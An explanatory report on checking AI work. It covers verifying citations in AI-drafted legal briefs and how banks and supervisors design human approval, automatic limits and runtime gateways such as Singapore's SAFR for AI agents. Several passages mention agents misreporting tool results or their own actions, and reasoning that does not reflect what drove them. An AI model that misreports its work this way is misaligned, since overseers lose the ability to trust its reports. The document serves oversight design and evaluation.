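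Suppose five of the 60 citations in a brief are false. An experienced lawyer reads it without opening any sources and suspects 20% of the false citations and 10% of the real ones. The lawyer will question six or seven citations, only one of which is false, and accept the other four false ones. Rereading the brief will not help much, because the text is the same. The lawyer needs information from outside the document, and the kind of information needed depends on the kind of error.

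| Error | How it looks in the draft | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A normal citation | Looking it up in a legal database |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Typical judicial wording | Searching the judgment for the words |
| Real case that does not support the point | A correct citation | Reading the relevant part of the judgment |
| Missing legal requirement | Nothing looks wrong | Comparing the draft with a list made from the rules |
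| Consistent mistake across many documents | Each document looks reasonable | Comparing months of documents by site or product |

For the first three, the reliable check is to open every cited source. Spot checks are a poor substitute. If $m$ of a brief's $n$ citations are false and a reviewer opens $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false citation is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

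If a document has 60 citations and five are false, a reviewer who checks six at random has a 42% chance of finding a false one. If only one is false, the chance falls to 10%. Sampling is not enough here because a lawyer must not file even one invented case, though it is a sensible way to estimate a system's error rate over thousands of decisions.

Software can do part of this work, and programs that check citations already exist. Looking up a case or searching a judgment for a quotation is an exact task that needs no language model. A second language model is less suitable because it may fail to flag the same invented case. A lawyer still has to read the judgment to decide whether it supports the argument. In *Ayinde*, many of the real cases that the solicitor cited in the Qatar National Bank claim did not support the points made.

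The reviewer should also leave evidence of the check. A firm could require a copy of the relevant page for each citation, with the supporting passage highlighted. A reviewer can still highlight the wrong passage, but cannot easily produce a page from a case that does not exist. A partner can look through the copies before signing, which takes much less time than repeating the research.

Checking citations would not have told Purolea about process validation, because an AI draft that leaves out a requirement has no citation for it. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to list what the regulations require before reading the draft, since reading the draft first can make its headings seem complete. Someone who knows the field has to write the list, because the same AI could repeat the omission.

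No experiment has measured how many more errors these checks catch in law firms or drug companies. A law firm could find out cheaply by putting false citations into old briefs and asking its reviewers to check them. It should not put them in live documents, because a reviewer might miss one and file the document.

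## Bank supervisors and the limits of approving AI agents' actions

A lawyer can look up every citation in a brief before filing it because there may be only a few dozen, but a bank that uses AI agents to pay invoices or process loans may have to check thousands of proposed actions a day. Financial supervisors took up this problem in 2026, but most of what they published is advice or opinion with no legal force.

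### From a single score to a chain of actions

A loan officer can compare the single number from a credit-scoring model with the application, but an agent takes a series of steps in which later ones depend on earlier ones. An agent that handles small-business loans might read the applicant's accounts, look up the company in a public register, work out its annual income, send the figures to a credit model, write a decision letter and email it. If the agent mistakes a quarter's income for a year's, the credit model will work correctly but on the wrong figure, and the agent will write a fluent letter explaining the refusal. A loan officer who sees only the score and the letter will have no reason to object.

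Mitchell and colleagues describe other ways in which agents are hard to follow. An agent can use a software tool with the wrong inputs, misreport what the tool returned, or refer to a tool that does not exist. Its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. When several agents share a task, one may fail to pass on information that another needs. Agents also produce long technical records faster than anyone can read them. The person approving the steps is often also the user who wants the task finished.

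A bank can have people approve an agent's plan, its intermediate results or its final action. Approving the plan takes the least time, but the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving the final action gives the bank a last chance to prevent harm, though by then an early mistake may be hard to see.

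Checking only an agent's finished tasks can be as safe as checking every step. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 96 tasks in 1,000 will contain at least one mistake. Reviewers who check only finished tasks and catch half of the faulty ones will miss about 48. If they instead check all ten steps and catch half of the mistakes at each, about 49 tasks will still be faulty, and the bank will have paid for 10,000 reviews instead of 1,000.

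The extra reviews help only if people catch more when they review one step at a time. At a catch rate of 80%, about 20 faulty tasks would remain. Reviewers might manage that, since a misread income is easier to notice beside the accounts than from the finished letter alone. But with ten times as many reviews, they would probably have less time for each.

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, has a framework for AI agents in all industries. It recommends that organisations require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the human oversight still works. Irreversibility is a useful criterion in banking, because staff can correct a draft letter the next day but often cannot recover a payment to a fraudster.

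### Fifty hours of approvals a day

The number of approvals matters as much as where they come. If agents ask for 1,000 approvals a day and each takes three minutes to consider properly, the work takes 50 hours. In general, for $n$ approvals of $m$ minutes each and a working day of $h$ hours, a bank needs

$$\frac{n\,m}{60\,h}$$

reviewers. With an eight-hour day, that is 6.25 people doing nothing else and taking no breaks. If the bank assigns one person to the job, that person has under 29 seconds for each approval.

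Even seven reviewers would not be enough if the requests arrived unevenly. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 arrive in the hour before a payment deadline. Seven people who spend three minutes on each request can review 140, so the other 160 payments will miss the deadline unless the reviewers speed up to 84 seconds per request. A bank that sets its number of reviewers by the daily average will therefore review payments least carefully when it is busiest.

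The number of approvals grows with every checkpoint. An agent that handles 250 loan applications a day and stops for approval four times on each generates 1,000 requests a day. If the bank doubles the number of applications or checkpoints, it needs twice as many reviewers, although the agent can probably handle the extra work with little delay.

Review already seems to be expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running cost, roughly three times the 20 to 25% spent on the language model's processing. These figures cover one kind of agent and don't measure how many mistakes the reviewers caught, but they show why banks would like to review less.

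### What supervisors published in 2026

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three private meetings with banks and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that their usual method of *validation*, the checks a firm makes to confirm that a model works, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. That method relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is not realistic for the most complex systems. Participants also thought that agents "challenged" the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

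Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an analysis of regulators' recent publications, cites these remarks as evidence that regulators concede oversight cannot keep up with agents. But the firms made the remarks, and the Bank only reported them. The firms know their systems well, but they also pay for the reviewers, so they may have an interest in less review. The Bank's own position is less clear. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February show that the consortium, through which the Bank consults practitioners, discussed the same strain on human review. The June minutes describe a workshop group that still counted a human in the loop among the features that can make generative AI more transparent.

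In May, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a toolkit to help regulators supervise AI. It covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). IOSCO stresses human oversight, testing and the responsibility of company boards, according to *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit*, a summary by the consultancy iason. Shaping Tomorrow reports that IOSCO also noted experiments with using AI to oversee other AI, and growing concern about who controls such systems and is accountable for them.

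On 17 April 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on *model risk*, the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

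The new guidance still covers other kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It could therefore apply to a bank's credit model but not to the agent that decides what to do with the model's score. The agencies still tell banks to let their own risk management and governance practices guide the controls on excluded systems, in a footnote quoted in a company blog post, Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026). But they do not tell banks how many approvals a person can reasonably handle, or how to check that the person's review works.

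Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, have argued more directly for human checks. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, told Bloomberg that people should check the results when banks use AI to assess credit, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. She said the checks should come at numerous points, not just at the end of a long process. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in fraud detection and customer identity checks, provided that banks keep at least "some minimum level of human on the loop". The officials therefore do not seem to expect a person to approve every result in those two tasks.

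The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, went furthest towards setting requirements. Its guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI. Institutions must consider how autonomous an AI system is when they assess its risk, and apply stricter controls to uses such as credit decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Basic policies are enough for low-risk uses such as proofreading emails.

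The first part of the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) guidelines on AI risk management takes effect in October 2027, but institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on human oversight, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will also consult in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need. In the draft it published in November 2025, MAS wanted oversight to take account of automation bias and decision fatigue and to include a record of interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. Such a record would give a bank some of the data it needs to test whether its reviewers make a difference.

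The publications have different status:

| Publication | Status | Approach to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England roundtables | Firms' opinions, not Bank policy | Several firms want more testing, monitoring and limits |
| IOSCO toolkit | Non-binding advice to regulators | Includes them, with both human oversight and testing |
| US model-risk guidance | Guidance with no enforceable standards | Excludes them |
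| EBA interview | Comments by officials | Human checks at many points, fewer for some tasks |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 | Controls that match the risk, with more guidance to come |

None of these is legislation. The MAS guidelines carry the most weight because they set out what institutions' own supervisor expects and by when. In the United States, the OCC says it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but only if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). In the EU, a bank that lets an agent refuse loans must still obey the GDPR's binding limits on automated decisions, which EBA officials' comments in interviews do not change.

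### Singapore's check before each action

MAS has also worked with banks and technology companies on a design called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which they published as a proposal in July 2026. It is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out. The design is based on the premise that agents act too quickly for people to intervene in practice, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026).

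SAFR puts software between the agent and the systems it acts on, such as the one that sends payments. SAFR has four parts, according to Fintech News Singapore. One identifies the agent making the request, and another stores the bank's rules. A "disposition engine" compares the proposed action with the agent's authority, the rules and the bank's risk thresholds. An audit log then records the proposal, the rules applied and the result in a form that reveals tampering.

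The disposition engine can approve an action, reject it, send it to a person, or approve it but flag it for monitoring. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay known suppliers up to $10,000. The engine could approve a $4,000 payment to a regular supplier, reject one to a country the bank does not deal with, and send a $30,000 invoice to a member of staff. It could also approve a $9,500 payment but flag it because the supplier usually charges less. If only 50 of 1,000 actions a day went to a person, one reviewer would have more than nine minutes for each.

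The other 950 would depend on the thresholds. If an agent wrongly sent 200 payments of $9,000, each would be below a $10,000 limit, but the total would be $1.8 million. Citigroup's order system had a similar weakness in 2022 because its hard block applied to individual share orders and not to their total. A bank should therefore also limit the agent's total payments per day and per recipient.

A bank can add SAFR in two ways. The agent can produce a record of each action it proposes, or a separate gateway can intercept the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer where an agent might misreport its actions, because it does not rely on the agent's records. But the gateway may receive only a payment instruction, without the invoice that shows why the payment is wrong.

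The white paper includes examples from companies such as Mastercard, Visa and the Singaporean bank OCBC, covering payments, investment advice and dealing with clients. These examples can show that companies are able to build such checks. To show that the checks reduce losses, companies would have to compare the mistakes that reach customers when the checks are in place and when they aren't.

### The case for a person at each consequential step

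The main argument for keeping human approval is that a bank cannot test an agent against every situation it will meet. An agent chooses its own steps, so its developers cannot list every possible sequence in advance. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing many-step behaviour costs much more than testing a single answer, so most organisations cannot afford to do it thoroughly. They conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is working.

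Limits also catch only the problems that the people who set them anticipated. A $5,000 payment can be within the agent's authority and still go to the wrong person. An employee who knows the customer may find the payment odd even though it breaks no rule.

Monitoring catches some of these mistakes, but only after they have happened. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, staff check 100 of them, and a software update raises the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 2%. Before the update, staff had a 39% chance of finding at least one error each day, so finding one is weak evidence that the rate has risen. After the update, they still have a 13% chance of finding none. They might need a working week to be confident that something has changed, and by then the agent has made about 100 errors, 75 more than usual. The bank may be able to correct the extra errors if they are badly filed documents,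 but not if they are large payments to strangers.

Another argument for human approval is that it makes a named person responsible for the decision. If an employee approves a loan refusal after looking at the file, the applicant can ask that employee for reasons and point out a mistake. An employee who has 29 seconds and sees only a summary cannot give reasons beyond the agent's own, so the applicant loses this advantage. The argument therefore supports approval for a limited number of important steps, with enough time for each.

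### The case for moving people away from approvals

Those who want people to set limits and test systems argue that staff who approve actions all day will not keep reviewing them properly. In the words of Mitchell and colleagues, "oversight degrades the overseer". The work causes approval fatigue and gives reviewers less practice in looking for evidence and questioning answers, and they come to rely on shortcuts. They may take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is right. Programmers who supervised coding agents assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests, and lost touch with the code they were supposed to review.

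Much of this evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users, so it may not apply equally to bank staff who check payments. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent may learn to repeat mistakes that a tired reviewer missed. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so this could happen if they treat the reviewer's approvals as evidence of good work.

Unlike human reviewers, automatic limits are not affected by fatigue, and they can cap the damage from an unforeseen mistake. If an agent can pay out no more than $250,000 a day, the bank knows the most it can lose in a day through that agent's payments, even if it cannot predict what will go wrong. Human approvals cannot give the same certainty, however many the bank requires. A human check that catches few errors can make a bank less safe if managers raise the agent's limits because they trust the check.

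The loss of skill is a problem for this approach too. Staff need to understand the work to set a sensible limit or recognise a strange pattern, and someone watching a dashboard has even less contact with individual cases than someone approving them. The Business Times reports that HSBC is considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices. Many people who know what a normal transaction looks like work in those offices. If a bank replaces them with agents, it may struggle ten years later to find people who can review the agents' actions or set their limits well.

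Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight but give reviewers more support. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills in the underlying work and designing software that makes them stop and think at important moments. To preserve those skills, a bank could have each reviewer process some applications without the agent every week.

Using a second AI system to check the first would avoid human fatigue, but both systems may fail in the same ways. Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time and a second system catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all of the agent's mistakes, 0.2% of actions will still be wrong. If it can recognise only half of them, 1.1% will be. The bank would need people to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

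In practice, the two camps want fairly similar arrangements. The EBA's officials accept fewer human checks for some tasks, and SAFR keeps human review for some actions. Pan suggests that a large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. It is harder to settle who decides which actions are consequential. A bank saves money each time it classifies an action as routine, so supervisors should look closely at how it classifies actions and whether it changes its criteria when reviewers fall behind.

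### Measuring whether a checkpoint works

Pan writes that the industry will need evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. A bank can collect this evidence from its own reviewers by planting mistakes among the actions sent for approval, having a second person review some cases independently, and recording what reviewers change.

Airports have long planted fictional threats in X-ray images. These measure how often screeners catch known kinds of threat, and give them something to find in a job where real threats are extremely rare. But a good result applies only to the kinds of threat in the test images, and a screener might still miss a new kind. Similarly, a bank that always planted the same wrong account number would not learn whether its supervisors catch other errors.

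Planting mistakes to test reviewers is harder in a bank. A test image only needs to look right on one screen, but a payments reviewer might check an invoice, the supplier's record and past transactions. If a false supplier exists only on the approval screen, the most careful reviewers will realise it is a test. The bank must create matching test records and make sure no money moves if someone approves the payment. A gateway like SAFR's would be a natural place to stop the payment.

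A bank with 1,000 approvals a day could plant five mistakes among them each day, which would take about 15 minutes of reviewers' time. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 mistakes planted over 20 working days, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to judge the checkpoint as a whole, but not individual reviewers. With seven reviewers, each would have seen about 14 planted mistakes, and someone who caught 11 of them could have a true catch rate from about 52% to 92%.

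The bank should also plant some unusual but correct payments. Otherwise, a reviewer could get an excellent score by rejecting everything unusual, which would delay many legitimate customers' payments.

Blind second review can reveal natural mistakes, which may differ from those the bank thought to plant. A second reviewer examines the same actions without knowing what the first decided, and a third person settles any disagreements. If the first reviewer finds $a$ real errors, the second finds $b$, and they have $c$ in common, the estimated total number of errors is

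$$\hat N = \frac{ab}{c}.$$

For example, suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors in 2,000 actions, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 errors. Together the reviewers found 36, so both missed about four, and the first reviewer caught about 75%.

This calculation assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If there were ten more errors that neither could have seen from the approval screen, the estimate would still be 40. The second reviewer should therefore have access to the original documents and should not see the agent's explanation. Reviewing 2,000 actions at three minutes each takes 100 hours, so a bank could do it twice a year and use planted mistakes in between.

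A bank can judge whether a checkpoint is worth its cost by recording what reviewers change. The override rate counts a corrected spelling and a stopped fraud alike, so the bank should also record the type of change and the loss it prevented. Suppose reviewers cost $40 an hour. At one checkpoint, they take 50 hours a day to review 1,000 small payments and prevent two $500 errors, so the bank spends $2,000 a day to save $1,000. At another, they take eight hours a day to review 50 large payments and prevent a $20,000 error about once a week, so the bank spends $1,600 in a five-day week to save about $20,000. The bank could replace the first checkpoint with automatic limits and sample checks, and keep the second.

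Pan notes that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. The bank should then be able to state the checkpoint's purpose and test whether it serves that purpose. For example, if a checkpoint exists so that someone can explain a loan refusal to the applicant, the bank can ask the reviewer to explain a sample of refusals using the case files.

A bank can also use planted mistakes to find out how much work reviewers can handle. It could randomly give them 100 approvals on some days and 300 on others, then compare what share of the planted mistakes they catch. If the share fell from 80% to 50%, the bank would know that 300 was too many. To detect a loss of skill, it could have reviewers work through cases without the agent every few months and compare their results with those of colleagues who still do the work by hand.

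The bank would have to repeat these tests whenever the agent changed. A new version may make fewer mistakes but different ones, and reviewers who had learned to spot the old ones could be worse at catching the new ones. The bank should also test again before it gives an agent new tasks or higher limits, because reviewers who are good at catching mistakes in supplier invoices may not be good at catching them in loans.
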